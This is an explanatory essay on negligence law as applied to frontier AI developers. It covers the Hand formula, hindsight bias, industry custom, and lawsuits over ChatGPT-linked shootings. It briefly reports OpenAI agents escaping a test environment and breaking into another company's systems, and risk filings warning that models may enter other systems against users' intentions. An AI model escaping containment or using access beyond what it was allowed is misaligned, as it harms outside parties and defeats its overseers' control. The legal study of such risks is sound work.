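# The reasonable care standard for frontier AI developers and the limits of documented diligence

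## What negligence law asks of a frontier AI developer

Under negligence law, a part of tort law (the civil law of injuries), a person or company must compensate others for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonably prudent actor would take in the same circumstances. Courts judge it objectively, so an actor can be negligent despite good intentions. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

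Negligence law in the United States is mostly common law, which judges make case by case, and each state has its own version. Much of what follows also holds in Britain and Canada, whose tort law has the same roots.

Frontier developers document much of their safety work, but a developer can have a long record of careful steps and still have omitted the one that would have prevented the injury.

### The elements of a claim

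A claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose intruders copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. The intruders remove the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. They use the model to break into the control system of a chemical plant, and the gas that escapes injures three hundred neighbours, who sue the developer.

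People harmed by a model can have a negligence claim against its developer even if they never used the model or dealt with the company. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. A developer can also be liable for harm from a model it has not released. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan writes that negligence can cover harm that results from poor security against theft, risky use of a model inside the company, or open release of its weights.

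To show breach, the neighbours need to name an untaken precaution, a specific step that the developer could have taken and that reasonable care required. This might be a daily cap on data leaving the servers, which would have made a large file of weights slow to steal and the theft easier to notice. Courts consult precedent and expert opinion to decide whether a precaution was required. If the developer broke a safety statute meant to protect people like the neighbours, the court will often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability, but it is not sufficient unless a legislature has made it so. Judges may also use the Hand formula, which compares the burden of the precaution with the probability and size of the loss.

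Causation has two parts. The neighbours must first show that they would have escaped injury if the developer had taken the precaution. To do this, they must prove that the data cap would have stopped the theft and that the thieves needed this model. If another company's freely downloadable model would have served the thieves just as well, the claim probably fails at this step, however poor the security was. Evidence may also be scarce. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of AI-assisted crime may never learn that an AI system was involved.

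The other part of causation concerns the thieves' choice to attack the plant, which lawyers call an intervening cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse cuts off the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. This defence is harder to make because many AI researchers have warned of serious misuse and many frontier developers acknowledge the possibility. A developer that has published test results on its model's hacking skill would struggle to argue that a hacking attack was unforeseeable.

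The law clearly recognises bodily injury as damage, but when there are many victims, judges sometimes find ways to limit liability that they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate". A company also cannot pay more than it has, so once the possible damages exceed its total resources, greater potential harm does not increase the financial threat.

### Neighbouring rules of liability

Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious risk. Unlike negligence, it would require the neighbours to prove that people at the developer knew how exposed the weights were and carried on anyway.

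Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. American courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider, among other things, how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it and how common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify one day, but they report that courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities.

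Product liability applies to those who make or sell defective products. Some of its rules apply regardless of fault, while others are close to negligence despite its reputation for strictness, and the mix varies by state.

Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Negligence governs every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury, so a claimant does not have to classify the activity first. The alternatives would apply only if a court accepted that a model is a product or that training one is abnormally dangerous.

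His article defends negligence as the better foundation for AI liability, partly because he thinks strict liability could suppress useful releases. He also co-wrote the 2024 piece, so he is not a neutral observer. But his description of current law is narrower than his argument for negligence, and a reader who prefers strict liability can accept it.

### Software as a product

According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one.

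In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, however, a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot platform as a product and let all but one of the claims go forward, Dinçer (2025) reports in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. The claimant's 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on the platform. Dinçer thinks courts are increasingly abandoning the distinction between products and services, though she works for an organisation that helped to bring the suit. The ruling, on 21 May 2025, came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case. It will not be appealed, because the companies later settled without admitting liability, as The Nation reports in *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. OpenAI is still arguing, before another federal court in Florida, that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, according to Field (2026)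 in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Whether models count as products would matter less to the chemical plant's neighbours than to an injured user, because product liability generally depends on commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan's reading is that it would not cover stolen weights or a model in internal use, even if every state decided that models are products.

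### When a developer answers for a user's crime

Courts apply the idea of foreseeability flexibly, and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some have recently allowed suits against manufacturers that failed to install safeguards against misuse. Others have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they considered such suits socially undesirable or hard for courts to manage. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could divide over AI in the same way.

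Two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI now raise the issue. The larger group concerns Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes the dispute. According to one complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the 18-year-old's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI deactivated the account, but she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI says this description of its internal decision-making is false and denies that public relations or politics played any part.

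The alleged facts include a working detection system, a human review and a ban, but the claim depends on whether OpenAI also had a duty to report to the police. British Columbia has brought its own suit in California on similar grounds, and Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* notes that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities. His apology does not settle whether the law required a report. American law does not ordinarily oblige anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime, and the exceptions usually depend on a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

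OpenAI relies on that gap in the other group of cases, which concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These arguments apply less clearly to the stolen model, because the complaint there is that the developer guarded its own dangerous property badly, which is a more familiar kind of carelessness than failing to report a customer.

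### Losses without physical injury

Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan says that under present doctrine, a consumer defrauded by a sales agent built on a carelessly developed model has no negligence claim against the developer, and neither does a child who suffers severe distress after a model engages in sexualised conversation. He proposes that courts widen the duty by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs, so that developers must take care not to release agents that do what would be unlawful if a person did it.

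Under this limit, if the thieves had used the stolen model to empty savings accounts, the account holders might have no negligence claim against the developer, even if they lost a billion dollars in total. But the boundary is unclear. The 2024 article that Ramakrishnan co-wrote gave a model that hacks into bank accounts as an example of plausible liability under existing law.

### Decisions so far

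As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided the merits of a negligence claim over large-scale harm from a frontier model, though many claims have been filed. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that total in early September, after thirty new Tumbler Ridge complaints.

Most of the activity concerns whether and where the cases should proceed:

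- OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits on the ground that British Columbia was the better place to hear them. By 18 September it had filed dozens of motions to dismiss, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.
- In the Florida State University cases the claimants amended their complaints, and on 25 November Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported a further request for dismissal.
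- A federal judge in San Francisco ruled on 13 April 2026 that a suit for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, could continue beside a state suit for his mother's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the ruling concerned the overlap between the two suits. It did not address whether OpenAI had been careless.

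A California jury awarded $6 million in March 2026 to a young woman harmed by the design of Instagram and YouTube, but those are social media platforms. AI statutes set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Even Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died and about two dozen were injured, falls below it. Courts may be slow to provide guidance because tort cases often take years and the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment.

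### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, is drafting guidance on civil liability for AI. Its best-known works, the Restatements, organise the rules that courts already apply. For AI it chose a looser form called Principles. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, who leads the drafting, explained in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation, privacy or copyright.

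The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan as the other reporter, the American Law Institute's term for a principal drafter. Participants in the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include judges, academics, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and X.ai.

The work was still in development in May 2026, according to *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with Geistfeld. The interview topics included the product question and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page explains that only participants and the Institute's Council see the project's early drafts, and that a later draft becomes the Institute's position, which lawyers may cite in court,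 once the members approve it at an annual meeting. In November 2026 the project's documents were still behind a login, so judges in the pending cases appear to have no approved text to consult.

### What a developer's safety record contains

Documented diligence is the written record of a developer's safety work. At a frontier developer it typically includes:

- a safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them;
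- risk assessments and the results of those tests;
- a report published with a new model, often called a system card;
- audits and other outside reviews;
- internal records of incidents and of decisions about particular users.

Some of these documents describe specific dangers. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2025 system card in which OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. He adds that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point. Part of the record is now compulsory, because California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

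### Three separate questions

People arguing about such a record often conflate questions that are legally separate. One is how much care the company owed. For the stolen model, the question is whether reasonable care required a cap on outgoing data, given the cap's cost and what a thief could do with the weights. The standard is objective, so the company's paperwork does not determine the answer.

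Another question is what evidence shows that the developer took reasonable care. A security audit might be good evidence if the auditors examined outgoing traffic, but nearly worthless if they looked only at staff passwords.

Who decides the case also matters. In an ordinary negligence case, the judge rules on whether a duty exists, and the jury then decides whether the developer met it. A legislature can change this, for instance by protecting companies that complied with listed rules from suit, in which case a jury might never hear about the data cap.

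## How much care is reasonable when the possible loss is enormous

### The Hand formula

The Hand formula is the best-known way to decide whether a precaution such as the data cap was worth the burden. Judge Learned Hand stated it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an appeal about a sunken barge.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines while moving boats nearby, and soon afterwards all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank. Tugs at the scene had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended, since that would reduce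 the damages the owner could recover.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting the precautions is negligent if

B < P × L

He put no figures into the formula. He also held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

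As written, the inequality treats a precaution as if it removed the whole risk. Most precautions remove only part of it, so economists usually use a marginal form, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the reduction in expected loss that it brings:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one modern law-and-economics theorists use. But Hand did separate the harm a bargee could have prevented from the rest. A bargee would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored his protests, but he would have noticed the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage but bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

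### A trillion-dollar example

Suppose a frontier developer could delay a model's release for further safety work, at a cost of $40 million. The developer fears a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of damage. The extra work would cut the probability of that catastrophe over the next year from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected saving is

(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $1 trillion = $500 million

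The saving is more than twelve times the cost, so under the formula reasonable care requires the delay. If the lower probability lasted more than a year, the saving would be larger.

The break-even reduction is $40 million divided by $1 trillion, or 4 in 100,000. A delay that lowered the yearly probability from 100 in 100,000 to 96 in 100,000 would just pay for itself.

Whether the formula requires the delay depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe cost $1 billion, the damage figure in the AI statutes, the same halving of the probability would reduce the expected loss by only $500,000, and the formula would not require the delay. The two sides would balance at a loss of $80 billion. An event can therefore count as catastrophic under a statute even though the formula does not require the developer to spend $40 million to halve its probability.

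### Whether a test could detect the difference

No present test could measure a change of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Under the usual statistical conventions, an analyst who only counted catastrophes would need about 47,000 years of operation with the delay, and as many without it, to distinguish a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. Detecting the break-even change of 4 in 100,000 would take nearly 10 million years of each.

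Developers can test individual steps that could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose an attacker needs one forbidden answer from the model, and extra safety work cuts the share of attempts that succeed from 2% to 1%. Testers could detect that improvement with about 2,300 attempts on each version.

The improvement's effect on the probability of catastrophe is harder to estimate. If the developer's other controls limit an attacker to five attempts, his chance of getting the answer falls from about 9.6% to 4.9%. If he can make 500 attempts, and each has an independent chance of success, it falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%. If all of the 1 in 1,000 risk comes from attackers like him, the delay reduces the expected loss by about $490 million when he has five attempts, but by less than $7 million when he has 500. Reasonable care therefore requires the delay only when he is limited to five attempts,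 even though the test result is the same in both cases.

A claimant would therefore need evidence about attackers and the developer's other safeguards, as well as the test scores. A developer relying on the scores to show it had been careful would need the same evidence.

### Unknown probabilities and events that have never happened

The example assumed a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, but nobody knows the real figure for any frontier model. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin thinks all three variables are hard to apply to AI. Htin considers the burden undefined, because nobody can check a neural network line by line like ordinary software, the probability largely unforeseeable, and the loss unbounded.

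He proposes that companies report major failures and near misses to a central database, so that a risk counts as known once it has appeared there often enough. This would help with recurring faults, such as a trick that repeatedly defeats a model's safeguards, but the database would have no entries for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence of safety. If five companies had each operated for four years without one, that record would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk per company of one in a million, but also with a risk as high as about 14%. Newer models are more capable than the ones that produced the record, so the risk may have changed.

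Smaller incidents can provide some information about the early steps toward mass injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. That incident is evidence about how well containment works, but it does not show how often such an escape would end in mass injury.

A court can still use the break-even figure when it lacks a probability. The jury can consider whether a reasonable developer, with the evidence then available, would have expected the delay to reduce the risk by at least 4 in 100,000, without deciding whether the risk itself was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. Juries make similarly rough judgements in ordinary cases, and nobody measured the chance that the *Anna C* would break loose.

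Negligence law also does not require the same accident to have happened before. Courts generally consider whether the defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events that led to it. Hand thought it "not beyond reasonable expectation" that men working in haste in a busy harbour might do the job carelessly. Similarly, the neighbours of the chemical plant would not have to show that the developer foresaw an attack on that particular plant.

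### Losses with no agreed value

American agencies that weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules often value a life saved at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per life, a $1 trillion loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Courts do not use this figure when they award damages for a death, and their awards mostly reflect what the survivors have lost. A jury applying the formula would therefore have to choose a value or weigh the deaths without one.

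Human extinction makes the problem much worse. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so a $40 million precaution would be worth taking if it reduced the probability of extinction by 1 in 2 billion. Some people would also count the future generations who would never live, which makes the loss even larger. Almost any precaution then passes the test if someone can describe how it might help. The formula can't separate sensible precautions from useless ones at this scale, because nobody can tell whether a precaution changes the probability by 1 in 2 billion, or even whether it raises or lowers the probability.

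The full loss belongs in the calculation even if it exceeds the developer's assets. Insurance may not cover it either. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Costs and benefits for outsiders

A precaution can protect many people who never sue. If the data cap would have protected other possible victims as well as the plant's three hundred neighbours, its value includes the risk it would have removed for all of them.

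But a delay can also hurt outsiders. The $40 million in the example is only the developer's own cost. Hospitals, researchers and other users might lose $600 million of benefits while they wait for the model, and the developer would never have collected most of that in fees. If the court counts those losses, the burden rises to $640 million and exceeds the $500 million saving. A developer could fairly argue that a court that counts the harm a release might do to outsiders should also count the benefits they lose from a delay.

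The strength of this argument depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. Users would still receive the model later, so the loss is the value of having it sooner. A claim that earlier release would have sped up medical research needs evidence, just as the claim about catastrophe does.

Delaying a release also reduces the risk by less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If this halves the expected benefit of the delay, from $500 million to $250 million, the delay would still be worth its $40 million cost, but a more expensive precaution might not be.

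### More danger, more knowledge, more care

The legal standard is always reasonable care, but greater danger requires more care. Hand observed that a drifting barge is a greater threat when a storm is coming or the harbour is crowded. In one earlier decision he reviewed, the court found it negligent to leave a barge unattended despite storm warnings. In another, a bargee had gone away for the night before a storm arose, and the court did not blame the vessel's owner because no danger was apparent when the bargee left.

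If a test shows that a frontier developer's new model can break into industrial control systems, security that was adequate for the previous model may no longer be adequate. The developer's legal duty is the same, but the possible injury is worse, so more expensive precautions become reasonable.

Reasonable care also depends on what the developer knows. Under section 12 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, if a defendant has more skill or knowledge than most people, a court considers it part of the circumstances in which the defendant acted. A frontier developer that employs specialists in biological weapons or computer security therefore cannot defend itself by showing that an ordinary software company would have missed the danger.

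Developers do not escape liability by staying ignorant of the risks, even though the duty to act on what they learn may seem to punish them for testing. The standard covers what a company should have known, so failing to run a test that a reasonable developer would have run can itself be the breach.

### Developers' own warnings as evidence

Many leaders of frontier developers have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* collects some of these statements. It cites a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also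 cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a 3 in 4 chance that it goes well, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, not for negligence, and want an order stopping further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. But an injured person could use the same statements to argue that a developer foresaw the harm.

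Anthropic's IPO filing would be useful to such a claimant because it is more specific than an interview. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks, and that models could gain access to other organisations' systems against a user's intentions.

The developer can reasonably reply that Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole, not what one company's model will do in one year, and that a bad future could include outcomes for which nobody could bring a negligence claim. Companies going public also have reason to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that a sprawling list is common.

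Anthropic's most alarming warning is also conditional. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that advanced AI poses catastrophic or existential risks if companies develop and operate it without enough safeguards and oversight. Anthropic could argue that it provides those safeguards and that the warning therefore does not describe its own models. And if general warnings were enough to make a harm foreseeable, every harm from AI would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

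A developer might add that it could not have predicted how an autonomous system would behave. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the autonomy of modern AI systems obscures the foreseeability that traditional legal doctrines depend on. A system given a general goal can use a method that neither its user nor its developer had in mind.

A developer that has warned investors that its models may enter other people's systems without instructions has foreseen that kind of harm, even if it could not predict the method. Knowing that a model may behave unpredictably is a reason to limit what it can access.

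The rest of the reply is a strong argument against using the public estimates as the P in Hand's formula. Suppose a jury spread Amodei's 1 in 4 evenly over 25 years, a period he does not appear to have given. The yearly risk would be about 1.1%, and with a $1 trillion loss, a reduction of less than half of one per cent in that risk would justify a $40 million precaution. Developers would then have to adopt almost everything a safety team proposed, even though Amodei's estimate was not about the particular model or precaution at issue.

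Executives' public warnings can help show that a developer should have foreseen the kind of harm they describe, but they are weak evidence that a particular omission was unreasonable. To show that, a claimant needs evidence closer to the event, such as a test result or an engineer's warning about outgoing data. Relying on this evidence instead of the warnings would also give executives less reason to stop talking about the dangers in public.

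### Judging the precaution after the disaster

A jury considers the developer's decision after the harm has happened. It is supposed to judge the decision on what the developer knew or should have known at the time, but people find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects a decision that closely follows the Hand formula. They divided 76 Stanford undergraduates into three groups and showed each student slides with a recording of about 30 minutes. The case concerned a city that had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it during the winter. If ice or debris caught under the bridge, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge.

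The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The experimenters told participants that hiring the operator was reasonable if the yearly probability of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. One group decided, before any flood, whether the city should hire the operator. The other two groups learned that the city had not hired one and that a flood had followed, and they decided whether the city was liable. One of these two groups also heard a judge warn them about hindsight and instruct them to consider how events might have turned out differently.

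Because the bridge was new, this flood had no precedent, so participants had to estimate its probability from earlier events. Witnesses told them the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years.

| Group | Participants who thought the precaution necessary |
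|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| After the flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

More than half of those who knew about the flood condemned a choice that three-quarters of the first group had made. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

The experiment was small, and its participants were students who decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury. Kamin and Rachlinski also did not tell them that the claimant must prove the case. They acknowledged that a trial focuses attention on blame, which might explain some of the gap. They also raised the possibility that the first group was the one that erred, because people may underestimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. If so, developers may take too few precautions against an unprecedented catastrophe, while juries are too harsh on them afterwards.

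Later research supports the general finding, although no one appears to have directly repeated the 1995 experiment. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, participants read about a farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. Some read that the river stayed low, and others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. The effect was much weaker when the same people compared both versions, which suggests that they did not think the outcome should matter so much.

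Professional judges, too, may show hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan that found evidence of this.

The evidence is more mixed for the original laboratory work on hindsight, which Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, from the replication database FORRT, lists three attempts to repeat it. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants in its first study, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. None of these tested negligence verdicts, so the failures do not directly undermine the legal experiments, but they are a reason not to treat the size of the effect as settled.

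Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be sound reasoning. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* treats the outcome as possible evidence of how likely the harm was beforehand. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk of a catastrophe was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe happens within the year, the juror should be about 99% confident that the higher figure was right. The less people knew about the risk beforehand, the more they can learn from the event.

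But this shows only that the risk was probably high. The developer was negligent only if it should have recognised this from the evidence it had at the time, which did not include the catastrophe.

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways to reduce the bias. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to consider other outcomes. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened worked best. Courts can do this for floods because hydrologists have decades of river level records. In a frontier AI case, the two sides' experts could give very different estimates, and neither would have a comparable record to support theirs.

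### Where the formula gives an answer

The Hand formula works best when a precaution is cheap and every plausible estimate leads to the same result. Suppose the data cap cost $2 million a year and the theft of the weights could cause $10 billion of damage. The cap would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly probability of that damage by 1 in 5,000. If even the developer's expert accepted a reduction of 1 in 1,000, worth $10 million a year, the jury would not need to know the exact risk.

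The $40 million delay could be much harder to judge. If one credible expert thought it would reduce the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in a million, the expected saving would be $1 million. If another thought the reduction was 1 in 1,000, the expected saving would be $1 billion. The jury cannot use the formula to decide which expert to believe. In an ordinary negligence case the claimant has the burden of proof, so a jury that found the two experts equally convincing should decide for the developer, however large the possible loss. For this reason, some proposed tests would require more than cost-justified precaution.

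## When following industry practice counts as reasonable care

### Custom as evidence

Custom is what firms in an industry ordinarily do. When experts disagree about how much a precaution would reduce a risk, as they might over the $40 million delay, the jury can consider custom as more concrete evidence. If most frontier developers cap the amount of data leaving their servers, the cap is evidently practical and affordable, and a competent company should have known about it. If none do, the defendant can argue that no one in the industry thought a cap was worthwhile.

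Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, as quoted in Open Casebook (a library of free law textbooks), treats following custom as evidence of care but still allows a jury to find negligence. It treats departing from custom in a way that increases the risk as evidence of negligence, but not proof. Courts treat standards written by private bodies and recommendations from government agencies in much the same way.

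Judges in New Mexico tell jurors that compliance with industry customs or standards is evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive", according to the instruction published by NMOneSource. A Missouri court may disregard even unchallenged evidence of custom, according to vLex's *Section 12.4 Industry Custom* (2017). But a defendant is usually entitled to present such evidence. Iowa's Supreme Court reversed a verdict for a baseball player hit by a foul ball partly because the trial judge had not let the defendant high school present it, according to Justia's *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*.

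### *The T.J. Hooper*

The leading case concerns two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight on 8 March. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March after the tugs rescued their crews.

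Four other tugs on the same route had stopped at the breakwater on 8 March. The masters of three testified that they had received the weather reports that the government broadcast by radio twice a day from Arlington. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed the reports because their radios did not work properly. Both radios belonged to the tugs' masters, and one was home-made. One master said he would "certainly" have taken shelter if he had heard the reports, and the other said he "quite likely" would have.

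In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), no statute required the tugs to carry a radio receiver, and the trial judge, Coxe, relied on custom instead. He noted a captain's testimony that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and held that a practice so nearly universal obliged the owner to supply working sets.

The owner appealed, and Hand (1932) upheld the decision for a different reason, in an opinion of the same name. He saw no general custom among owners of supplying radios, because only one towing line did so and the others left it to their crews. The tugs' owner could therefore argue that it had been careful enough, since it had done no less than most of its competitors. Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what is required.

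His reasons for requiring a radio resemble the formula he stated 15 years later. A receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges could not manoeuvre well in a storm, and their crews could learn of some dangers only from the broadcasts. The barge owner was also at fault because its barges leaked and their pumps failed, so it recovered only half its loss from the tugs.

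Some later accounts overstate how far the ruling departed from industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes leaving out the radio as common practice, although the trial evidence was that nine tugs in ten had one. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", because some tugs had receivers and some did not. He added that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard" would not excuse leaving them out, but he did not need that principle to decide the case. Because some operators had thought the device necessary, he could say that they were right and the others "too slack".

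The data cap could raise a similar issue. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. One company's precaution is not a custom, but it would help the chemical plant's neighbours show that a cap was feasible and that another developer could have known about it. They would still need to show that the cap was worth its cost to the developer they were suing.

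How long a precaution has been available also matters. Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that reasonable care does not require cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. Radios were already in wide use by 1928, and limits on network traffic are ordinary security measures. A new way to detect deception in a model might exist only in a research paper, so it would be harder to argue that the industry had been slow to adopt it.

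Industry custom also deserves less trust when the people at risk have no say in it. The barges' owner had a towing contract and could have insisted on a tug with a radio, or paid more for one. The plant's neighbours buy nothing from the developer, and the developer's customers may never press it to protect those neighbours.

### Medicine and its exceptions

Doctors are the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. American courts have traditionally held that a doctor who follows accepted professional practice is not negligent, because lay jurors are poorly placed to choose between treatments and doctors often disagree. Choi explains that where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough, even if most practitioners would strongly object.

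In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists negligent even though they had followed their profession's standard practice. Barbara Helling had seen them for years before they tested the pressure in her eyes. By then she was 32, and glaucoma had permanently damaged her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine tests for patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, held that the doctors should have given the test anyway because it was simple, inexpensive and harmless.

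Under the Hand formula, the decision in *Helling* looks attractive. If a test cost $5, finding one case would cost about $125,000, which is arguably a small price for someone's sight. But this comparison leaves out the cost of following up false alarms and assumes that early treatment always works, which the court may have missed. Few other courts have followed *Helling*, and Washington's legislature passed a statute the year after the decision that tried to restore the professional standard.

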